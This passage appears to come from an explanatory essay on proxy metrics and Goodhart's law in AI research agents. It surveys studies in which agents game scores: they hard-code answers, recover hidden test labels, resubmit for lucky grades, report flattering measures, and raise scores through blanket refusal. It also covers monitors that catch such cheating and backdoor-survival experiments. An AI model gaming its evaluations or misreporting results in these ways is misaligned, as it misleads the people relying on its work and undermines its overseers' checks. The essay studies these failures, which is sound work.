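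The researchers then described the same task as finding an upper bound. They asked the agents to explore alternative approaches and report the most significant estimate. Both agents complied and wrote code that looped through combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance. The refusals seem to have depended more on the wording of the request than on the task itself.

A request for an upper bound can be legitimate, for instance when a firm needs to know how much damage an update could plausibly do. An agent doesn't need to refuse such a request if its report makes clear that it searched for the largest estimate. The agents could have reported that estimate, stated how many analyses they had tried, and warned that the estimate's p-value no longer had its usual meaning.

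### Is the fault only obedience?

Most of the large effects in these experiments came from prompts that asked for a biased answer. If a user wants to know whether support can be found, an agent that finds some has understood the request. Proxy substitution requires the agent to misunderstand what the person meant, so on this view the agents did not commit it, and the fault lies with the user or with developers who trained the agent to obey such users.

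This explains the results from the confirmation-seeking personas well. With neutral prompts, Claude Code and Codex supported the immigration hypothesis about as rarely as human teams did, so they showed no strong tendency to manufacture support on their own. If a manager says "show me that the update did no harm" and receives a selective analysis, the agent has not gamed the request.

But other people read these reports too. If the manager forwards the analysis to the board, its members will take "the update did not increase frustration" as an answer to the ordinary question. Whether the agent chose the analysis itself or the manager ordered it, the finding misleads them and fails as evidence, even if only the first case counts as specification gaming by the agent.

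Claude Code also did more than obedience required. The confirmatory prompt told it to select the results closest to the hypothesis, but it could have presented them and added that most of its estimates showed no effect. Codex received the same prompt and rarely changed its verdict. The experiment by Asher and colleagues is further evidence against a simple obedience explanation, since fully obedient agents would have accepted the blunt request as well as the disguised one.

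Some selection occurs even when an agent tries to avoid it. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna analyze data on immigration and support for welfare. The agent explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant. Obedience alone doesn't easily explain this. But there is less evidence for unprompted selection than for compliance, and other agents in the same paper showed no sign of it in some settings.

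### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration is a standard defense against p-hacking. Scientists publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't tune the plan to the results. This protection is weaker when a language model produces the data by labeling texts, because a researcher can run the model privately, see the labels, and adjust the prompt before registering a plan.

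*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes restoring the protection by using a model that nobody can access yet. The researcher develops a procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, statistical tests and rules for handling invalid answers. The registration also states which future models will qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to check. The researcher then runs the registered analysis on the first qualifying model to be released. A prompt that produces a false result with one model often does not with the next.

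The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before capable chatbots were publicly available. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the later day at least 53 percent of the time.

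The researchers could check 23 hacks in the review task against a later model, and 17 of them (73.9 percent) failed on the next one. In the diary task, 32 of 44 (72.7 percent) failed. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model before the registration, six failed on the first qualifying model afterward. The protection remained at 60 percent or more when the researchers simulated a dishonest researcher who registered the most promising hack. Real effects in the diary task were about as easy to detect with a later model as with a repeated test on the same model.

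These percentages are less impressive because the thresholds were low. Each test used only 100 items, and a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 flips about 31 percent of the time. Many "hacks" in the diary task could therefore have been chance results that would have disappeared in any new test. Only two combinations, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the paper's 59 percent threshold for statistical significance. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would block a prompt that strongly biases the labels of every model.

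The wait for a new model is short as long as companies release them so often; in the study, the median would have been about ten days. But waiting without registering would achieve little, since four of the six models released after the registration were still open to at least one hack. A dishonest researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Some registries discourage this by blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a set period.

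The method also has a limit that the experiments couldn't reveal, because every hack in them was a labeling error. Suppose the firm's agent tries dozens of customer groups and finds one in which frustration happened to rise after the update. If the next model labels the same messages accurately, it will find the same rise. To rule out this kind of fluke, the firm needs new customers as well as a new model. If the agent registers a plan to count replies, the measurement doesn't use a language model, so switching to a new release wouldn't change the count.

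## Optimizing a score that stands in for research quality

In the examples so far, the agent chose the measure or the analysis. People can also choose the measure, build it into a scoring program and leave an agent to raise the score for hours or days. Suppose the firm wants a program that labels support messages as frustrated or not. Staff label 500 old messages using the written definition, and the agent's score is the share of them that its program labels correctly. The manager cares about how well the program will label next month's messages, so the score is a proxy.

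The agent repeatedly proposes an idea, changes the code, runs the program and reads the score. If the score rose, it keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version. Programmers call this "autoresearch", after an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents improved a language model's training code over hundreds of unattended attempts.

The loop keeps anything that raises the score, whatever the reason. A better rule for spotting customers who gave up would raise it, but so would a lucky run. If random choices in training typically move the score by 2 percentage points, the best of 20 runs of the same program will score almost 4 points above the average run. A leak does more damage, because an agent that can read the 500 labels can copy them into its program and score 100 percent without getting any better at labeling new messages.

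*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning research, gives two reasons why the score that guides a search can differ from the score on a held-out test. Agents game metrics they report themselves, and they use the same data to guide the search and to pick the final entry. The paper cites an experiment with competition tasks in which picking the final entry by its held-out score, instead of its search score, raised the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the difference between the optimized score and true quality the "proxy-quality gap". This gap may widen as the search goes on, because a longer search finds more solutions that score well without being good.

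### Answers copied into the program

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran the loop on a problem from their own product, which checks recitation of the Quran from memory. The agent had to write a program that reads an error-prone automatic transcript, works out which verses the person recited and splits the transcript by verse. The score added up the program's errors on 258 recordings, so lower was better. An empty program scored 2.0. Claude Code and Codex made three runs each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

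Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code averaged 0.078. All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm, but Codex's programs also contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers each, most of them the answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code's programs contained none. The researchers had left this loophole open by accident.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a held-out test, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports and stopped runs from seeing each other's work. The memorization disappeared, and so did Codex's lead on the visible score. On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs were better at finding and splitting verses, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, but worse at rejecting recordings that weren't recitations. The lack of a good algorithm was evidently not why Codex had memorized answers. Because the researchers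 made all four changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them stopped the memorization. The best program from any agent now runs in the product, replacing one that people had refined for months.

Long searches don't always inflate a score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred iterations each. The agents received a score for each model but never saw the data used to compute it. On all eight datasets, the scores stayed close to results on held-out data. The agents did about as well when their only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best.

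The researchers' explanation is that successful strategies are simple. When they described a strategy to a fresh agent in at most 32 tokens, the new agent's model came within 5 percent of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't encode the quirks of thousands of scored examples. When they instead gave agents the scoring data and told them to maximize the score "at all costs", the score was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some of these tests also used small scoring sets or wrong labels to make overfitting easier.

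This is somewhat reassuring for the firm if it hides its labels, but 500 messages is a small set compared with the datasets in the main experiment, which each had at least 5,000 scored examples. The held-out data also came from the same source as the scoring data, so the experiment could detect overfitting but not a score that measured the wrong thing.

### Nine agents on one research problem

A larger experiment at Anthropic used a score to represent progress on a problem in AI safety, which is that people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from examples that a weaker model has labeled with some mistakes. A good training method lets the strong model outperform the weaker one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues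 had AI agents search for such methods.

The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $A_{\text{method}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher scored 60 percent, the ceiling were 80 percent and a method reached 75 percent, the PGR would be 0.75. The PGR is 0 when a method only matches the teacher and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

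Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, which came to 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. They shared findings on a forum, exchanged code and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents' best PGR was 0.97.

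Some of the methods were real ideas about the problem. One scored 0.75 by training the strong model only on examples where the teacher's label fit the strong model's own internal grouping of the data. But the comparison with people is inexact, because the two researchers tuned existing methods and didn't try to invent new ones. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so the test data guided their search even though they never had the labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had in effect become a validation set.

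The agents exploited this in several ways. Some trained the same method with many random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the random choices in training), kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Some used feedback from the scoring server to recover a few of the hidden answers. On a dataset of math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On a coding task that involved judging whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs against tests. They also worked out which programs had come from the same language model and whether that model's programs were usually right.

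None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extreme, such as ten across hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

Choosing the most common answer counts as gaming here because the PGR was supposed to measure how well a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, and this method would have scored just as well without the teacher. A company that only wanted correct answers would welcome the method, since it is a good way to solve math problems.

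Shortcuts are commonly caught with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differs from the training data. The agents' math problems came from one collection, and the out-of-distribution math problems came from a well-known competition. The coding test used harder problems than those in training. Some shortcuts passed both tests. The most common answer to a competition problem can also be the correct one, so a method that relies on this pattern keeps working. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the new data lacks the pattern the shortcut relies on, and the people who choose the test have to know or guess that pattern.

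### Other datasets and a production model

For this reason, the researchers also took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data and tested them on the math and coding data. They allowed changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on coding, where it relied on predictions that the strong model was bad at making. These results are better evidence of progress than the 0.97, since the agents hadn't developed the methods on the new datasets.

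Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method depends on the model's own preferences, and they suspect that their way of extracting these was too simple. They also tested only one idea. The trial therefore doesn't show that the method fails on large models, but it does show that the researchers could infer little about the model they cared about from a score of nearly 1 on two small models.

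### A score that is harder to game

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published a follow-up in August 2026 with a more careful score. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce unwanted behavior in small models. The study covered ten kinds of behavior, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team worked on one kind and had three to five benchmarks for it. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

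$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across all $k$ benchmarks:

$$G = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{k} \text{closed}(b)\right)^{1/k}$$

A method that closes 80 percent of the distance on one benchmark and none on another has an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single weak benchmark. The agents also never saw the test questions, and a monitoring model read their code before training and blocked any use of benchmark data.

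The top method for each behavior beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the researchers had kept hidden. After the runs, another monitor searched the traces for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. For 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers included none of them in their reported results. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning.

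To test whether the number of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the distance on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same behavior, it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

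Three other teams, each working on one benchmark for harmful requests, had a similar problem. Their methods raised scores on that benchmark but had almost no effect, on average, on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. Many methods scored well by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1 percent of the distance, compared with 28.6 percent for the methods they accepted. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests but be useless. Detecting this problem requires also measuring how often the model answers harmless questions.

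Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. The researchers tested four methods from different places in the ranking for two behaviors. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behavior and rates the responses from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

| Method's place in the ranking | Petri rating, deception | Petri rating, prompt injection |
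|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Around the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. For deception, the winning method did no better than the one in the middle. With only four methods per behavior, the researchers can't tell whether the gains stop or become too small to detect. But if the firm saw this pattern, it would have little reason to pay for the second half of the search.

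The check on general ability was also a rough proxy. It rejected a method only if a drop was statistically clear, and with 200 or 300 questions per test, it could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each method passed the check individually, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. Passing the check is therefore not enough evidence to report that a method "preserved capabilities".

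Comparisons with people need similar care. Anthropic gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to write an idea, with no chance to revise it after seeing results. For deception, Anthropic's summary compares the best method from the agents' long search, which closed 85 percent of the gap, with the human ideas, which closed 20 percent on average. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues point out that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores also biases the agents' result upward.

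In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65 percent of the distance to a perfect score, close to the 72 percent closed by the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was optimizing the Petri rating, so Petri could not serve as an independent check.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

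The Anthropic studies mostly report totals. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a 2026 post from the alignment team at the research organization Arcadia Impact, follows individual agents through three runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for about 16 hours, submitting work and seeing one another's submissions. The researchers could copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. An agent could lie, and the question about competition could influence its answer, so the answers are best read alongside what the agent did.

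In one run, agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing member from the others. They were scored on the model's accuracy on held-out data, as long as it stayed coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done valuable work, but the check-ins led the team to several exceptions. One agent abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another decided that the public score was uninformative and optimized directly for the held-out score. A third concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, because the leaderboard counted only its best result. It said it would have stopped much sooner without the competition.

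The run still produced useful work, but these tricks made its final score a less reliable measure of how good the winning method was. A person who knew the task well had missed the tricks.

In another run, the agents had to train a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input) into a model and make it survive further training. The score was too easy, and the agents reached the maximum almost at once. They then designed their own harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make backdoors survive. The researchers consider this by far their most successful run, and a repeat with one fewer agent had similar results.

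They suggest that agents with no score left to raise were free to pursue the purpose of the task, but the three runs had different tasks as well as different scores. A backdoor either survives more training or it doesn't, so the agents could easily think of a harder test that still measured the right thing. It would be much harder to invent a good test for an essay.

The remaining run asked the agents to collect evidence and write an essay arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models scored the drafts. The agents soon found that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, and they began to submit identical drafts repeatedly, hoping for a lucky score. The essay barely changed over about 150 submissions.

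The researchers tried to intervene three times:

- They asked the agents to try something new. The agents made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed how the judges' scores were weighted. The agents worked out the new weights, ran practice debates with models of their own and concluded that the score was still noisy.
- They supplied a draft that a human researcher had been writing, as a new starting point. The agents submitted it, saw a low score and dropped it.

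A repeat with a different Claude model and no interventions produced the same behavior, with some exceptions. After a restart cleared one agent's memory of the competition, the agent collected and analyzed posts from an online forum, the sort of work the researchers had wanted. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

The researchers caution that the essay task may have suggested that misrepresentation was acceptable, because they had fixed the conclusion in advance and told the agents to argue for only one side. Their interventions also conflicted with the original order to maximize the score, so an agent that ignored them was still following its first instructions. The run is therefore better evidence that noisy judging encourages agents to resubmit than that they would do so in an ordinary, open-minded investigation.

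### Selection inside two AI scientist systems

Sometimes the score is part of the research system itself, and users may not notice it. For *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and a similar paper-writing system, The AI Scientist v2. Both generate several candidate experiments and use an internal reward function to decide which to develop or report. To find out what influences this choice, the researchers ranked candidates within sets of five by their results on training and validation data. They then reversed the test results, so that the top-ranked candidate had the worst test result.

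| Candidate the system selected | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, reversed test results | AI Scientist v2, original results | AI Scientist v2, reversed test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test results had changed, so both systems were using them to choose. Preferring a good test result isn't foolish in itself, since it is normally a sign of a good method, but the paper then wrongly presents the same number as an independent check. Much of the fault lies in the design, because both systems' developers had made test results available to the selection step.

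Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and altered the test labels so that one would look worse. Consistently reporting only the more flattering measure would have suggested deliberate misuse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure was listed first. It reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where that came first, even when it was the less flattering, and reported both measures in 17 of the 20 runs where the color-based one came first. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as the training loss or one it invented. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse, but a reader who had asked for a particular measure would still have received a different one without an explanation.

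Changes to the data had a larger effect. In another experiment, the researchers gave the systems test data in which 20 or 30 percent of the labels were wrong, so a legitimate method should not score much above 80 or 70 percent. They found no sign that either system had accessed the test data during training. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or generated its own, and in four of those it reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent. Its papers did not always mention the change. The researchers attribute this to internal feedback that favors quick solutions with high scores.

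Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old, so current systems may handle data and instructions better. But a stronger model wouldn't necessarily fix the selection problem if it still saw the test results before choosing what to report.

### Surprise as a score

A score can also stand in for something as vague as whether a finding is worth knowing. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no question. The system proposes hypotheses, tests them and uses the results to decide where to look next. To estimate how promising a finding is, it measures how much the finding surprises a language model.

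The system asks the model $n$ times whether a hypothesis is true, then shows it the result of the analysis and asks $n$ more times. If $k_1$ answers are "true" before the result and $k_2$ after it, the model's estimated belief changes from

$$\frac{1 + k_1}{2 + n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1 + k_1 + k_2}{2 + 2n}$$

The finding counts as a surprise if the belief crosses 50 percent. Suppose the hypothesis is that customers on the firm's most expensive plan are less frustrated than others. If 8 of 10 answers are "true" before the analysis and 1 of 10 after it, the belief falls from 75 percent to about 45 percent, and the system looks for more hypotheses in that area.

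This proxy matched human judgment much better than the alternatives. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering rated 1,620 findings from four datasets. They were surprised by 67 percent of the findings from searches that used the change in belief. The shares were 11, 15 and 21 percent when the search instead asked the model directly whether a finding was surprising, interesting or useful. The score seems to work because it measures how the model's answers change, which is closer to the meaning of surprise than the model's answer when asked whether a finding is surprising.

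But the raters found the results of all four searches about equally interesting and useful, so the score's only advantage was in finding surprising results. Those results may also be false. The system tested 500 hypotheses on each dataset, so many that some findings could easily be due to chance, and chance findings may be especially likely to contradict what a model already believes. In a sample from one dataset, annotators judged about 98 percent of the experiments valid and correctly carried out, so coding errors probably don't explain most of the surprises. But a flawless analysis can still produce a chance finding, which would surprise an expert as much as a real discovery.

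## Comparison with reward misspecification in reinforcement learning

An agent that keeps every change that raises its score is doing something close to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. Rewards that are poor proxies for the intended goal are an old problem in that field. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, and other researchers have since proved theorems about when a reward can go wrong. These findings apply to data analysis only to the extent that the two situations are alike.

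In reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is the program's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to raise $J$. The designers choose the reward function, and it is misspecified if it ranks some behaviors differently than their true objective does.

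### The robot that flipped the block

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers added partial rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, with a reward of 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, which should be possible only when the arm is holding it.

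During design, one version of the reward measured the brick's height from the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. Turning the brick upside down lifts that face off the table, so the arm learned to flip the brick instead of picking it up. Under another version, the arm didn't stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward.

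Krakovna and colleagues suggest two more conditions for the stacking task: the brick's top face has to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face has to line up with the top of the other brick. These would rule out flipping, but people know to add them only because somebody has already seen the robot flip the brick. Designers can easily miss a condition that no robot has violated yet.

### When a reward is hackable

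Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this problem. Two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. For the robot, $\pi$ could be a clumsy attempt at stacking that sometimes succeeds, and $\pi'$ could be reliable flipping. If flipping earns more of the programmed reward, the switch looks like progress during training, but the robot no longer stacks anything.

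A proxy reward can omit part of the true objective and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because the robot can't increase it by cleaning fewer rooms overall. If the reward covers only the attic, it is hackable, since it favors cleaning the attic alone over cleaning both other rooms.

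The cleaning robot has only eight options, one for each combination of rooms. Most learning programs can also adjust the probabilities of their actions, which rules out safe proxies except in trivial cases. The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the program can start from some policy and change its action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If two rewards are unhackable over such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies in the set identically. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and policies that depend only on the current state.

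The reason is that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. A small change in the policy changes these counts. If two rewards rank policies differently, some change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other, and the program can make that change when the set of available policies is open.

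The theorem covers the set of all policies and the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, so ruling out policies that do badly on the proxy gives no protection. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has an unhackable alternative that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the finite-set result, which fails if the policies' counts all lie on one line.

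A language model samples each token from probabilities that training can adjust smoothly, so the main theorem plausibly applies to training a research agent. If a firm lets its agent choose only among three approved reports, the situation is closer to the finite case.

The theorem doesn't predict that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never cause trouble, because training may not find the harmful change. Their definition also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, such as a policy that earns little reward for washing dishes but happens to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward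 than the base policy.

The natural baseline for the firm is what the manager would have done without the agent's report. By this standard, a crude measure of frustration does no harm if it leaves the manager's decision unchanged. The reply count could still do harm. If automatic confirmations raised the count and the manager withdrew a harmless update as a result, the manager would be worse off than with no report.

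### What happens when an agent picks the best score

Suppose the firm's agent writes several candidate programs for labeling frustrated customers, scores them on the 500 labeled messages and keeps the best. Let $M$ be a candidate's score and $G$ its true quality, meaning how well it will label next month's messages. Both are in standard deviations from the average candidate, and together they follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$. True quality is then

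$$G = rM + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise that is independent of the score. Since $Z$ averages zero at every score, a candidate with score $m$ has an expected true quality of $rm$. This applies to the winner as well:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{best}}] = r\,\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{best}}]$$

The highest of 20 standard normal values averages about 1.87. If $r = 0.5$, the winner's expected true quality is about 0.93. Choosing by score therefore improves true quality, but the score makes the improvement look twice as large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

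The same arithmetic applies to the search for a significant result. If the update had no effect and the agent picks the most favorable of 20 independent estimates, that estimate will, by chance alone, be about 1.87 standard errors above zero on average.

With normally distributed values, a larger search still helps. The best of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24 and an expected true quality of 1.62. True quality falls only if higher scores stop predicting higher quality among the top-scoring candidates. For example, suppose one candidate in 100 contains a copy of the 500 labels. That candidate gets a perfect score and beats every program without the copy, but it labels new messages only as well as the average candidate.

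| Number of candidates | Chance that the winner copied the labels | Expected true quality if no candidate copies | Expected true quality if 1 in 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.52 | 0.01 |

The best score rises throughout the table, but true quality peaks at around 20 candidates and then falls almost to zero. A trial with five candidates would probably not include a copier, so the firm might conclude that a larger search was safe. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?*. A defect that affects only the top 1 percent of scores has little influence on the outcome until the number of candidates approaches 100.

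### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The normal model above is the regressional variant, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. This happens with any imperfect measure, but more selection still improves true quality, though by less than the score rises.

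In the extremal variant, very high scores occur only under unusual conditions, where the measure no longer tracks the goal. The programs with copied labels are an example. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports another, in which an agent had to build a hierarchy of clusters and was scored on their coherence. The agent raised its score by making the clusters smaller, until the deeper levels contained single items and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers then restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs with more than 150 attempts, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once, and it did not question whether they were achievable. The researchers concluded that the criteria conflicted.

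The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure by means that don't advance the goal. Suppose the manager believes that reply counts measure frustration and tells staff to close every support exchange after five replies. The count will fall, but customers with unsolved problems will become more frustrated.

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal label for interventions like this one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it more broadly. In its example, a scoring model favors long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so picking the highest-scoring answer yields a longer answer but not a better one. Manheim and Garrabrant would treat this as a regressional or extremal problem, because the researcher picks among existing answers without lengthening any. In their usage, the firm's agent can cause an extremal failure by picking a program, but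 a causal failure requires someone to act on the measure, as the manager did.

The adversarial variant involves someone with different goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The payment created the conflict between their goals, and a leaderboard can do the same with research agents. When Anthropic's agents used feedback from a scoring server to recover hidden answers, they were not hostile to the researchers, but they could get a higher score without serving the purpose of the research.

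### When more selection lowers true quality

Each of these variants except the regressional one can make true quality fall as selection gets stronger. Whether it does depends largely on how often the measure makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues study a score that equals true quality plus an independent error, where true quality has an upper limit. A very high score could come from an excellent candidate or from a huge error. If errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are so rare that excellence is the better explanation, and adding candidates keeps improving the winner's expected quality. With the somewhat thicker tails of a Laplace distribution, that quality levels off. With heavy tails, where huge errors are fairly common, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the winner's expected quality returns to the average.

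The correlation $r$ doesn't determine which of these happens. In the heavy-tailed case, a higher correlation only delays the decline. If errors are largest among poor candidates, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random choice. In one simulation with this kind of decline, the score still ranked candidates correctly about 83 percent of the time.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing a measure harder is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result about training language models. Developers often penalize a model for departing from its original behavior. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high reward under this penalty without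 becoming any more useful.

These declines seem to be uncommon in practice, at least for small searches. Gui and colleagues examined public data on 65 combinations of a task and a reward model (a model trained to score answers), with 32 answers per question. True declines were rare, and all of them involved writing code. In a separate test on math problems, one reward model was given the answers without the questions. Its accuracy was highest when it chose among four answers and about 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 256. But even 256 answers is a small search for an agent that runs for days, and performance that rises over the first few dozen candidates could still fall over the next thousand.

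### The two failures compared

The mathematics above assumes that something selects behavior by its score. This assumption fits the robot well, but it is less clear that it fits an agent that answers a question about frustration by counting replies.

| | Robot that flips the brick | Agent that counts replies |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the proxy | The designers | The agent |
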